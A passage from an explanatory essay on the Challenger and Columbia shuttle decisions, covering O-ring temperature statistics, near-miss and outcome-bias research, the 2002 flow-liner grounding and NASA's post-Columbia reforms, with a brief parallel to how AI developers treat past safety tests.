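The burden of proof shifted again the next morning, this time over ice. Water left running to stop the pipes from freezing had covered parts of the launch tower in it. Rockwell International, which built the orbiter, had never seen a launch in such conditions and could not predict where the ice would go. Robert Glaysher, a Rockwell vice-president, testified that he had told the 9 a.m. meeting that Rockwell could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. Aldrich recalled that Glaysher had described a small additional risk that nobody could quantify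 and had not insisted on a delay. NASA's own engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich decided to proceed. John Peller, Rockwell's vice-president of engineering, said that he had never used the words "no-go" but had said "we cannot prove it is safe", which was what NASA normally asked contractors to prove.

The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and concluded that the ice had not caused the accident. But it also thought NASA appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

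### What never reached the top

After the teleconference, at about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. Mulloy reported that rough seas had driven off the booster recovery ships, and that NASA might lose the parachutes and parts of the boosters' nose sections. The launch rules required the managers to discuss the weather in the recovery area but did not cover the temperature of the joints. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings. He later told the Commission that the problem belonged at his level, had been resolved there, and had required no waiver. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, replied that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

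At 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told Lucas, the Marshall director, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold but that everyone now agreed to launch. They were counting the engineers' silence at 11 p.m. as agreement. Lucas told the Commission that the position was unanimous. When questioned further, he acknowledged hearing that some people at Thiokol had first recommended against launching below 53°F, but he had also seen Kilminster's signed recommendation to launch. He passed nothing on because he was outside the chain of command for the launch.

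Rogers asked four senior officials whether they had known before the launch that Thiokol had objected: Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas, the head of Kennedy Space Center, and Jesse Moore, who was in charge of space flight at NASA headquarters. None of them had. The Commission considered it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts, and Thomas said that they would not have. The Commission was probably right, although such claims are easy to make after a disaster. Aldrich had gone ahead that morning despite Rockwell's reservations, but Thiokol's first recommendation was much clearer than Rockwell's.

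### The flights missing from the comparison

The best argument against the engineers during the call was that soot had got past the seals on a warm flight. The Rogers Commission listed every flight before the Challenger accident that had damage in a field joint, shown here in order of joint temperature.

| Joint temperature | Flight | Damaged joints | Type of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53°F | January 1985 | 2 | erosion |
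| 57°F | February 1984 | 1 | erosion |
| 58°F | January 1986 | 1 | erosion |
| 63°F | April 1984 | 1 | heat damage |
| 70°F | November 1981 | 1 | erosion |
| 70°F | August 1984 | 1 | erosion |
| 75°F | October 1985 | 2 | gas past the primary ring |

The table leaves out the flights without damage, so it cannot show how often damage occurred at a given temperature. Finding out whether rain makes driving dangerous would similarly require counting the safe journeys as well as the crashes. Among the flights in the table, the link between temperature and damage looks weak because damage occurred across the whole range and the warmest flight had as many damaged joints as the coldest.

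According to the Rogers Commission, the managers had compared only the flights with damage. When the Commission compared all the flights, it found damage on three of the 20 at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below.

A short calculation shows how unlikely this would be by chance. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 flights (those of the fourth flight sank), and seven had a damaged field joint. If temperature made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven is

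7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.004,

or about 1 in 250. That slightly overstates the evidence, because anyone who groups the four coldest flights together has already seen where the damage falls.

Damage was also linked to temperature among flights with the same leak-test pressure. The test was another possible cause of the damage, because NASA had raised the pressure in the field joints to 200 psi, which blew more holes in the putty. Six of the seven damaged flights and all four of the coldest came after that change. Of the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure, damage occurred on all four cold ones and only two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature had no effect, the probability that all four cold flights would be among the six damaged ones is about 1 in 90.

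This analysis required only a list of launches and a few minutes of arithmetic, but the Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done it. NASA had little interest in such work. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), an article on NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis, opens with the remark "Statistics don't count for anything" from Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability.

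### From 53°F down to 31°F

After the accident three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, used the 23 flights to estimate the danger at 31°F, which they took as the launch temperature. Their paper, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), relies on data that, as Hancock (2020) explains in *Case Study*, record how many of the six primary field-joint rings showed erosion or let gas past on each flight. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of a yes-or-no event changes with some other quantity. Here the event is damage to one ring, and *p* is its probability. The odds of damage are *p* divided by (1 − *p*), and the fitted equation gives their natural logarithm:

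log-odds = 5.085 − 0.1156 × temperature in °F.

At 60°F the log-odds are −1.85, so the odds are about 0.16 and the probability is 0.16/1.16, or 0.14. At 31°F the log-odds are 1.50, so the odds are about 4.5 and the probability is 4.5/5.5, or 0.82. On average, a launch at 60°F would damage slightly less than one of the six rings, and a launch at 31°F about five.

Lower temperatures fairly clearly raised the odds of O-ring damage, but the size of the effect at 31°F is uncertain. Simonoff (1999) fitted the same model to the 138 rings, nine of them damaged, and found that each additional degree multiplied the odds of damage by 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 0.98. That range matters little near 70°F, where most of the flights were, but 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest flight. As a rough check, holding the prediction at 70°F fixed and varying the slope across its interval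 gives a probability of damage at 31°F anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.99. The estimate also depends on how people count damage. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* gets 0.82 from one version of the data and 0.99 from another.

A shuttle can survive damage to a primary ring because the secondary ring may hold. Dalal and his colleagues estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. These estimates are less certain than those for damage because they required further assumptions about events that had hardly ever happened. But they suggest that NASA could have greatly reduced the risk by waiting for a warmer day. If the true risk was near 13%, Challenger would most likely have returned safely, which would have added a colder flight to Mulloy's experience base.

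A statistical model cannot show that a curve keeps its shape beyond the data, but knowing the mechanism can make this more or less believable. In tests after the accident, the Rogers Commission found that a compressed ring at 75°F sprang back five times as readily as one at 30°F. Further tests simulated the opening of the joint with an initial gap of 0.004 inches, the probable average in the joint that failed. The ring did not seal at 25°F and was marginal at 40°F and 50°F. It sealed consistently, with no gas getting past, only at 55°F. With a wider gap, rings usually sealed even at 25°F, so cold alone did not make every joint fail. Still, the engineers' pre-launch limit of 53°F, which they had taken from experience and could not justify by calculation, was close to the temperature at which a joint with the narrower gap sealed reliably.

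Ice inspections had delayed the launch to 11:38 a.m., when the air was 36°F. The Commission estimated that the coldest part of the failed joint was 28°F, give or take five degrees. Cameras recorded smoke coming from the joint 0.678 seconds after ignition.

### Tufte's charge against the engineers

Edward Tufte, a specialist in data visualization, argued in *Visual Explanations* that Thiokol's engineers were at fault for not presenting the risk more convincingly. He said a graph of damage against temperature for every flight, with the forecast marked far to the left, would have made their case at a glance. A design writer wrote in AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* that if the engineers had sent Tufte's graph to the managers, "it would have saved the astronauts".

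Boisjoly helped write a reply defending the engineers, *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 1996), a lecture updated for *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2002. The forecast temperature was far outside the range of successful launches, and the engineers had said so. They had also asked for the data needed to explain the January 1985 damage but had not received them. They had warned their managers and NASA that continuing to fly without an explanation could be catastrophic. *Representation and Misrepresentation* argued that the engineers had done what their profession and ethics required.

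Tufte has a point about the evidence. The managers objected that temperature did not separate the damaged flights from one another, and data from the undamaged flights would have answered them. Boisjoly relied instead on how black the soot was, which was sound engineering but easier to dismiss as an impression. It is much less clear that the engineers deserve the blame. They had an afternoon to prepare, whereas NASA and Thiokol had had a year since the cold flight to study the effect of temperature. The Commission faulted both organizations for not doing so.

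A graph might not have saved the crew, despite claims that it would have. It would still have shown no flight below 53°F, so managers who demanded proof of failure could have called the data inconclusive, as Kilminster did. But Thiokol could have stopped the launch by keeping to its first recommendation, so a better graph needed to persuade only Lund or one of his three colleagues to hold out. Lund said he changed his position because he could not prove that the motor would fail, and a graph would not have given him that proof, though it might have strengthened his resolve.

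### A flawed process, or people following the rules

The Commission blamed the decision process. It found that Marshall's managers tended to resolve serious problems internally when they should have reported them upwards. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

Vaughan reads the evening as conformity to NASA's rules, and much of the testimony fits this reading. NASA had a rule about recovery weather but none about joint temperature, and of the two, the managers reported only the weather. Hardy deferred to the contractor, and Reinartz asked for dissent before closing the call. The Commission also acknowledged that NASA had followed the formal review procedure for the flight.

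There is less evidence about the managers' motives. Mason said that Hardy's and Mulloy's remarks had made little difference to him and would have affected junior engineers more than managers. Boisjoly thought the managers were under great pressure to launch. Lund said Marshall's objections had made him wonder what he had missed, which sounds more like losing confidence than knowingly taking a risk. All of them were explaining themselves after seven people had died, and nobody had recorded the four managers' reasoning at the time.

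Vaughan's account is weakest on the failure to tell Aldrich. Aldrich testified that the programme's rules clearly required project managers to bring critical problems to him and, through him, to headquarters. The rules left Mulloy and Reinartz to judge whether a dispute over a part whose failure could kill the crew was still critical after Thiokol withdrew its objection, and Mulloy could argue that the withdrawal had ended the problem. But more than two hours before the main call began, Lovingood, who worked under the same rules in the same office as Reinartz, had already advised telling Aldrich.

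## Why surviving a near miss reassures people: the arithmetic and the experiments

On the eve of Challenger's launch, Mulloy objected to a new temperature limit partly because the shuttle had flown 24 times without one, returning each time. NASA was later similarly reassured by flights that had survived being struck by foam from the fuel tank, until a foam strike led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. A run of safe returns is evidence that a design is safe, but a short run is weak evidence, and if the vehicles keep coming back damaged, the same run can be evidence that the design is unsafe.

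### What 24 safe flights can establish

Suppose every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in a loss, whatever happened on the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)^24. To find the highest loss rate compatible with such a record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

So a vehicle that was lost on almost 12% of its flights could still have produced NASA's record. To lower the limit to 1%, NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights in a row. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000.

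Feynman found that people at NASA held both of those last two rates. Their estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. Twenty-four flights could hardly settle the disagreement, because the chance that all of them would return was about 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should have ended up only 56% confident in the managers' figure.

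The shuttle had flown so few times that it made sense to look at other rockets. A range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for the mistakes that engineers find and fix in a new design, and put the failure rate of a mature solid rocket at about 1 in 50. Special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100, but he thought 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled its risk from booster failure.

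NASA officials rejected the comparison because the shuttle carried people, and so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He noted that they defended this view with NASA's history of successful missions, but would not use history to estimate the failure rate. He estimated that rate to be on the order of 1%. Jones reports in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* that NASA adopted probabilistic risk assessment after the accident to get more accurate figures.

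The calculation also assumes that the next flight will be like the previous ones. Challenger's joints were more than 20°F colder than those on any earlier flight, so the 24 returns were even weaker evidence about that launch.

Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are making the same inference. They write that when a model passes its safety tests and its release causes no serious incident, people take this as validation of both the model and the tests. A popular model goes through far more than 24 trials, so its developer can learn a lot about common failures, but much less about rare ones or about how a more capable successor will behave. Barkett and colleagues therefore want developers to produce new safety evidence for each generation of models instead of relying on the last generation's record.

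### Why a damaged return is bad news

Feynman also argued that if the true risk is not tiny, flights should produce troubles and near failures well before they produce a loss. Engineers can use these events to estimate the risk even from a short record, but a count of losses alone leaves them out.

In an invented example, a company has built a new vehicle and thinks there is a 10% chance that its safety margin is thin.

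| | Thin margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company gives it beforehand | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of losing the vehicle on a flight | 5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of damage on a flight that returns | 30% | 5% |

The vehicle flies once and comes back damaged. To update its estimate, the company multiplies each starting chance by the probability of what it has just seen:

thin margin: 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.0285

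wide margin: 0.90 × 0.999 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0450.

The chance that the margin is thin is now 0.0285/(0.0285 + 0.0450), or about 39%, almost four times the company's estimate before the flight. If the company ignores the damage and records only the safe return, it leaves out the last factor in each line and gets about 9.6%, slightly below its earlier estimate.

The gap widens with more flights. Suppose 24 flights all return, seven of them damaged, and the flights are independent of one another. A company that counts only the returns would put the chance of a thin margin at about 3%, but if it also counts the damage, it should put the chance at about 98%.

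Some of the relief people feel after a safe landing is justified. Suppose that losses happen only on flights with damage, and that the company learns of the damage while its vehicle is still in the air. Its estimate of the chance that the vehicle has a thin margin should rise from 10% to 42%. When the vehicle lands, the estimate should fall to 39%, because a vehicle with a thin margin is less likely to survive damage. The landing reverses only a small part of that increase, but someone who learns of the damage and the landing at the same time can easily react to the landing alone.

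The result depends on damage being more common when the margin is thin. If vehicles with wide margins came back damaged just as often, the company could learn nothing about the margin from the damage. This is why engineers can legitimately set aside an anomaly once they have explained it.

### Counting cracks as successes

People can also lose this information by changing what counts as a failure. Feynman found an example in the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. The blades in one of their fuel pumps kept cracking.

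As far as Feynman could reconstruct, NASA's original rule required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. NASA later applied the rule to separate components, including the pump. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted a cracked blade as a failure, which kept the factor of two meaningful, because a cracked blade can run for some time before it breaks completely.

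NASA set the limit at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, which was when the earliest cracks then known had been found, so the limit included no safety factor of two. Its defenders replied that it was conservative because one pump had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that was 1,900. They had picked the best of three samples. The other two had run for at least as long and had 17 cracked blades between them. Later tests found cracks after only 1,150 seconds.

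The last argument for the limit was that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure. Feynman noted that no engine had ever failed under that definition. He accepted that the argument might be right, since three engines had run for a long time with a few cracked blades and none had broken. But he objected that nobody knew whether a crack would always grow slowly enough for the blade to last a whole mission. By then the estimates for the engines differed as much as those for the whole shuttle. Marshall's engineers put the chance of failure at about 1 in 300, and their managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

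The shuttle's software engineers, by contrast, had a separate group test their programs as a suspicious customer would. If the group found an error, the engineers treated it as very serious and traced its cause, even though it had harmed nobody. The group had found only about six such errors in all. Feynman thought this system was of the highest quality, which suggests that people at NASA could learn from a fault before it hurt anyone. But he also reported that managers had recently proposed cutting the tests as unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history, treating the good record as a reason to drop the checks that had helped produce it.

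### The lucky manager

The optimism of NASA's managers might have come from pressure to meet schedules and defend budgets. Psychologists have looked for similar optimism in people with much less at stake. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a fictional space mission. In different versions, the manager's decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which the mission escaped failure partly by chance.

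Participants gave the manager similar ratings after a near miss and after a success. Their ratings after a failure were significantly different. This held for both the students and the people who worked for NASA.

If managers who make the same decision deserve the same rating whatever happens next, then the manager whose mission failed deserved the same rating as the other two. By grouping the near miss with the success, the participants judged the manager by an outcome that luck had decided. Dillon and Tinsley worry that nobody then asks the lucky manager to explain a risky decision, so both the manager and the organization miss a chance to learn from it.

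This is a form of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates read descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with the results. The students rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision maker, or their willingness to let that person decide for them. They understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, but they still took the outcome into account.

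The first of those experiments had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it online with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), after registering their plan in advance. They also showed each person only one outcome, whereas participants in the original rated decisions with different outcomes. The new design is closer to ordinary life, because managers never see what would have happened with different luck. The bias appeared again. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the result as successful because the effect appeared in the same direction, which is a weaker standard than finding an effect of the same size.

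### Feeling safer with the same odds

In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley had participants make risky choices themselves instead of rating someone else's decision. Some participants first read about earlier near misses. Screenshots in the online supplement show that the groups in one experiment saw nearly the same material. Everyone saw data on failures, and one group also read a final paragraph about near misses. The students entered daily operations and could look up estimates of wheel damage. They could earn payoffs, which gave them some reason to take the task seriously.

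People who had read about near misses chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley explain that the near misses made the risk feel smaller without necessarily lowering participants' estimates of the probability of failure. They suggest that people form the feeling through quick associations and the estimate by applying rules.

The distinction helps to answer the fair objection that what looks like complacency could be a sensible correction, since someone who has overestimated a danger should relax a little when nothing happens. Such a correction would lower the participants' estimates of the danger, but lower estimates do not seem to explain their choices. The explanation in terms of associations is more tentative, and Dillon and Tinsley call it speculation.

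If they are right, an official may keep quoting the correct failure rate but no longer worry about it, and repeating the figure would then do little good. In *Close encounters*, an article on preparing for natural disasters, Dillon says that facts about costs and probabilities may not be enough to make people act. She thinks near misses change people's memory of how dangerous a hazard is more than their estimate of how likely it is.

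A study of gambling supports a similar conclusion. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* describes two experiments, with 51 and 104 participants, in which people played a wheel of fortune. Players who had neither won nor lost anything rated themselves luckier when the wheel stopped close to a major penalty and less lucky when it stopped close to the jackpot. The size of the effect depended on whether the pointer stopped just before or just past the prize or penalty. Because a wheel has no safety margin, the experiments cannot show how people misjudge one, but they do show that a narrow escape can feel like good luck even when it has changed nothing.

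The same pattern appears with hurricanes. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) proposed that information about earlier near misses makes people underestimate the risk of the next storm and take fewer precautions. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), the participants included professional risk experts as well as members of the public, and near misses made both groups less careful.

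### When a near miss alarms people

Near misses sometimes make people more careful instead of reassuring them. Dillon attributes the difference to how people interpret the event. People who see a disaster that they avoided conclude that the system is resilient and take more risks, while those who see a disaster that almost happened conclude that the system is vulnerable and are more likely to take precautions. Evidence of harm pushes people towards the second interpretation. A hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city can be interpreted either way, depending on what people say about it afterwards.

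The shuttle's O-rings complicate this account because their damage was visible. At the readiness reviews, presenters compared the damage with what a ring could survive, which made it sound like proof of resilience. Visible damage may therefore not alarm people if it is presented with a safety margin.

It can also be hard to tell whether luck was involved at all. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied when near misses lead to complacency and when they lead to action, using scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. They counted only good outcomes that depended on chance as near misses, and left out disasters that people averted by a last-minute effort. The researchers decided what was chance in their scenarios, but engineers whose backup seal has held must work out for themselves whether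 it was reliable or they were lucky. If they trust the backup, they will not think they have had a near miss.

Leaders may affect whether their staff recognise a near miss. Peter Madsen, a professor of business who studied near misses at NASA after the Columbia accident, told Design World that people find it hard to see an event as a near miss when nothing obviously bad came of it. He and his co-authors found that people were better at recognising near misses when NASA emphasised the significance of a project, and when leaders emphasised safety more relative to goals such as efficiency. This implies that production pressure can do harm before anyone decides whether to stop, by making people less likely to notice a narrow escape.

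Outside the laboratory the evidence is mixed. In 1996 people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions, according to research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that Dillon describes. Dow and Cutter had looked for evidence that people ignore a second warning after a false alarm, and did not find it. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, cites some research in which a near miss made farmers more cautious and other research in which it made them feel more in control and less at risk. It also cites research suggesting that any extra caution may fade with time.

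### From scenarios to organizations

Most of the near-miss experiments used vignettes, short written scenarios in which researchers can change one detail and keep the rest the same. This makes it fairly clear that the near-miss information caused the difference in people's choices. It is less clear how large the difference would be among engineers who had handled the damaged part, would have to defend their decision to colleagues, and knew the crew.

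People may also react differently to imagined dangers than to real ones. Reinhardt's *Imagining Worse than Reality* compared people who had evacuated from real hurricanes with survey respondents who considered hypothetical ones, and found stronger reactions to the hypothetical storms. This is a reason not to apply percentages from a vignette to a launch decision. It doesn't show whether vignettes exaggerate or understate the effect of near misses, because that effect is a difference between two groups who both read about an imaginary hazard.

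The experiments also leave out much of what happened at NASA. Participants typically read about near misses in one sitting and decide alone, while NASA's engineers dealt with the same damage repeatedly, in groups, over several years. Groups might correct their members' complacency or reinforce it. Dillon treats this as an open question and asks which view the group would adopt if some members had experienced a reassuring near miss and others an alarming one.

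The studies are also not independent of one another. Dillon and Tinsley worked on most of them, and in an article on why organizations fail to learn from near misses, Tinsley credits Dillon, Madsen and Jennifer Logg with making the underlying research possible. Outcome bias has firmer support because a different team reproduced it with a large sample.

Sedlar and colleagues' (2023) review of 33 studies, which Barkett and colleagues cite, is the broadest source of evidence from working organizations. It found normalization of deviance in all five industries it covered. Barkett and colleagues infer from this that the process comes from how organizations manage risk under competitive pressure, regardless of what they produce.

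Because the pattern appears across industries, NASA's culture alone is unlikely to have been responsible. The claim about competition is harder to support, because the review covers only high-risk industries and does not compare them with similar organizations that face little competition. The vignettes also give some reason to doubt it, since near misses reassured people who faced no competitors or launch deadlines. Competition may speed up the process without being necessary to start it.

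## Shuttle flights that were stopped, and what NASA changed after Columbia

NASA kept flying the shuttle despite O-ring damage until it lost Challenger, and despite foam strikes until it lost Columbia. But these two cases cannot show how often NASA ignored warning signs because, as Perrow pointed out, investigators study the systems that failed.

Suppose two agencies each find 100 dangerous faults. The careful agency stops work for 90 of them, and the careless one stops for 10. If one in ten of the ignored faults leads to a disaster, the careful agency has one disaster and the careless one has nine. Investigators would find an ignored warning behind every disaster, so both agencies would seem to ignore warnings every time. To see how the agencies differ, investigators would also have to count the faults that led to a stop.

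Decisions to stop are harder to study than disasters because they seldom lead to a commission of inquiry, and nobody can be sure that the fault would have caused harm. A few shuttle cases cannot show how often such decisions are made, but they allow a comparison between the faults that NASA stopped for and the faults that it flew with.

### Cracks in the fuel lines

On 17 June 2002, engineers doing a routine inspection of the shuttle Atlantis found a small crack in a flow liner, a thin metal sleeve inside the pipe that carries liquid hydrogen to a main engine. *A trying summer for NASA* (Harwood, 2002) lists 11 such cracks that inspectors had found across all four shuttles by 10 July. The longest measured 0.3 inches (8 mm). If a crack grew and a piece of metal broke off, the engine's pump could suck it in and fail catastrophically.

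The engineers did not know what had caused the cracks or whether they were dangerous. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Safety concerns ground shuttles* quotes a NASA spokesman as saying that this uncertainty alone was enough to ground the fleet. Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, stopped preparations for Columbia's 19 July launch. He says in Harwood's *Space shuttle flights off until at least September* (2002) that tests had made him less worried, but that he still needed to understand the cracks and how they might grow, and that until then "we will not fly."

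Dittemore thought all four shuttles had flown with the cracks for quite some time, perhaps since the programme began 21 years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cracks in Fuel Lines Ground All Shuttles*. Like Mulloy in 1986, he could have argued from the shuttles' safe returns that the cracks were harmless, but in 2002 the burden of proof was on those who wanted to fly.

It became lighter as the summer went on. Harwood reported in *Columbia expected to leapfrog station flights* (2002) that by 26 July Dittemore was planning to resume flights, although engineers were "still searching for that elusive root cause", and had not ruled out flying without repairs. On 1 August he approved a plan to weld the cracks and polish out tiny flaws that might become new cracks. Atlantis flew in October. Jeffrey Ashby, one of its astronauts, said before the flight that the repair team had worked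 with very little pressure to get back on schedule.

### Why NASA stopped for the cracks and not the foam

Atlantis lost a piece of foam 33 seconds into that October flight. The foam came from the bipod, the fitting that held the orbiter's nose to the fuel tank, and struck one of the boosters. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the initial recommendation was to classify the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with earlier losses of bipod foam. The shuttle programme instead made it an "action", a less serious category, and set its due date after the next launch.

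Dittemore, who had grounded the fleet for the cracks a few months earlier, attended the readiness review for that next launch with Linda Ham, another senior manager. They heard that the foam was not a safety issue. Neither questioned the argument, and Dittemore let the shuttle fly. In January 2003, while Columbia was in orbit after its own foam strike, Ham wrote to Dittemore that the rationale "was lousy then and still is".

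NASA most likely grounded the fleet for the cracks and not for the foam because the cracks were a new problem. They may have been 20 years old, but nobody at NASA had ever examined them and approved a flight. Grounding the fleet for the foam would have meant admitting that reviewers had been wrong to accept it before. Keith Cowing, a frequent critic of NASA, had told the Lawrence Journal-World in June that safety had never mattered more in the agency's culture. The grounding was good evidence of how NASA treated new problems, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat familiar ones.

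The cracks were also easier to measure than the foam loss, because inspectors could examine the liners on the ground before a launch. The shuttle discarded its tank on every flight, so engineers had to judge the missing foam largely from pictures.

Engineers expected to repair the liners without dismantling the propulsion system, and to launch seven or eight weeks after deciding to go ahead. They had no comparable repair for the foam. The expected liner repair made it easier to keep the fleet on the ground in 2002, but it doesn't explain why Dittemore grounded the fleet, because he stopped work on Columbia before engineers had settled on a repair.

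Clear responsibility probably mattered less. Dittemore took charge of the cracks himself, but a manager was also responsible for the foam, and that manager's deadline did not delay the next launch.

The schedule may have mattered more. NASA had committed to launching a key section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the programme had handled the summer's problems well, but found that the grounding had used up the slack in the schedule. Stopping for one fault may therefore have made it harder to stop for the next. A worker told the Board that nobody wanted the schedule to affect decisions, but "it probably does."

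The Board said only that the schedule may have subtly influenced how managers handled the October foam strike. Schedule pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because NASA had also kept flying after losing bipod foam years earlier, before this deadline existed.

### What the welds left unsettled

After the Columbia accident, NASA went back to testing the liners. James, Dawicke and colleagues traced the cracks to vibration caused by the hydrogen flowing past in *Fracture Mechanics Analysis of LH2 Feed Line Flow Liners*. One of the two types of liner vibrated mainly at about 3,500 cycles per second, and the engines ran for about 500 seconds, so the metal could go through 1.75 million cycles in a single flight.

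They then calculated how long a crack would take to grow across most of the 0.75-inch strip of metal between two slots in the liner. They could not show that the liner would last long enough if the crack started at a size that ordinary inspections could detect. The liner might therefore not last long enough even with a crack too small for inspectors to find.

SpaceNews reported in *Space Shuttle Fleet Set for Return to Flight Sept 28* that the 2002 welds were meant to restore the liners to their design condition. But liners built to that design had cracked, and the welds did not reduce the vibration. Polishing may have helped, since it removed small flaws where cracks could start.

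*Probabilistic Fracture Mechanics Analysis of the Orbiter's LH2 Feedline Flowliner* reports that other analyses, using worst-case assumptions, had predicted that a liner could fail in a single flight. If the shuttles had really flown with cracks for years, those assumptions were too pessimistic. The new study replaced them with statistical estimates. Engineers who wanted to check the original reasoning had little to work from, because the records of the first investigation were "substantially incomplete", according to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2004). Dittemore was right to stop the flights, but he resumed them with less understanding than he had first demanded.

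### After Columbia

Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A 1.67-pound (0.76 kg) piece of bipod foam had made a hole in its left wing during launch. The Board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the next flight.

Several of the reforms address steps between noticing a warning sign and stopping. New cameras and inspections in orbit would help people notice damage. The Mission Management Team, which made decisions during flights, would train for emergencies in which the crew might die and the facts were uncertain. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also wanted an independent technical authority, a group of engineers outside the shuttle programme who would control technical requirements and any waivers. Managers responsible for the schedule could then no longer waive requirements themselves.

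The Return to Flight Task Group (2005), an outside panel that NASA set up to assess its work, judged in June 2005 that the agency had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations. The hardest problems were stopping the tank from shedding debris, hardening the orbiter against it and repairing damage in orbit. NASA had removed the foam ramps at the bipod, but the panel warned that the tank "will always shed debris", perhaps in pieces large enough to do critical damage.

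Before the next launch, seven of the panel's members wrote much more critical observations. In the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005), they described "false schedule pressure" that had led NASA to pass over better technical solutions. When it became clear that a repair capability would not be ready in time, the programme decided that the flight did not need one. Officials called the tank the "safest ever", though nobody had established how safe the old tank was or how much the new one had improved. At a design review in February 2005, a senior manager said, "Items don't have to be certified to fly", and nobody in the room objected.

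NASA had also founded an Engineering and Safety Center to strengthen its independent expertise. Ralph Roe, of the centre, formally asked for a pause to evaluate the computer models NASA was building to assess debris. Crippen and colleagues report that the programme ignored his request, although the centre and other organizations later did limited reviews.

### Foam again, July 2005

Discovery launched on 26 July 2005, and the new cameras recorded a large piece of foam coming off the tank. NASA (2005) estimated that the piece was 24 to 33 inches long and up to 8 inches thick. It weighed about a pound (0.45 kg) and missed the orbiter. The next day managers grounded the fleet until engineers could explain the foam loss, as Harwood (2005) reported in *Foam loss grounds shuttle fleet again*.

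NASA treated this near miss as a disaster that had almost happened, probably largely because people remembered Columbia. A piece of foam that missed the orbiter would have caused much less alarm in 2002, when managers took little action after a piece struck a booster.

However, NASA had relied on past flights when it decided to launch. The foam came from the protuberance air-load (PAL) ramp, a long wind deflector on the side of the tank. NASA had left the ramp in place because it had caused few problems. "Clearly, with the event we had, we were wrong", said the programme manager, Bill Parsons, in Astronomy's *NASA grounds shuttle fleet again*. The ramp had shed foam before, on an early Challenger flight, according to Flight International, but NASA thought it had solved the problem.

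Wayne Hale, who took over from Parsons, told a conference on risk that the foam loss had not been among the top risks NASA expected on the flight. "Our mistake was that we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss", he said, as quoted in *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says* (2005). The reforms had made it easier to notice damage and to halt launches after a flight, but NASA had still trusted a part because it had caused little trouble.

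In August managers aimed to launch again in March 2006. By November they still could not explain the foam loss and had found cracks in the foam of another tank, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Is Still Puzzled by Discovery's Foam Loss* (2005). The next shuttle flew in July 2006.

### Two votes against launching

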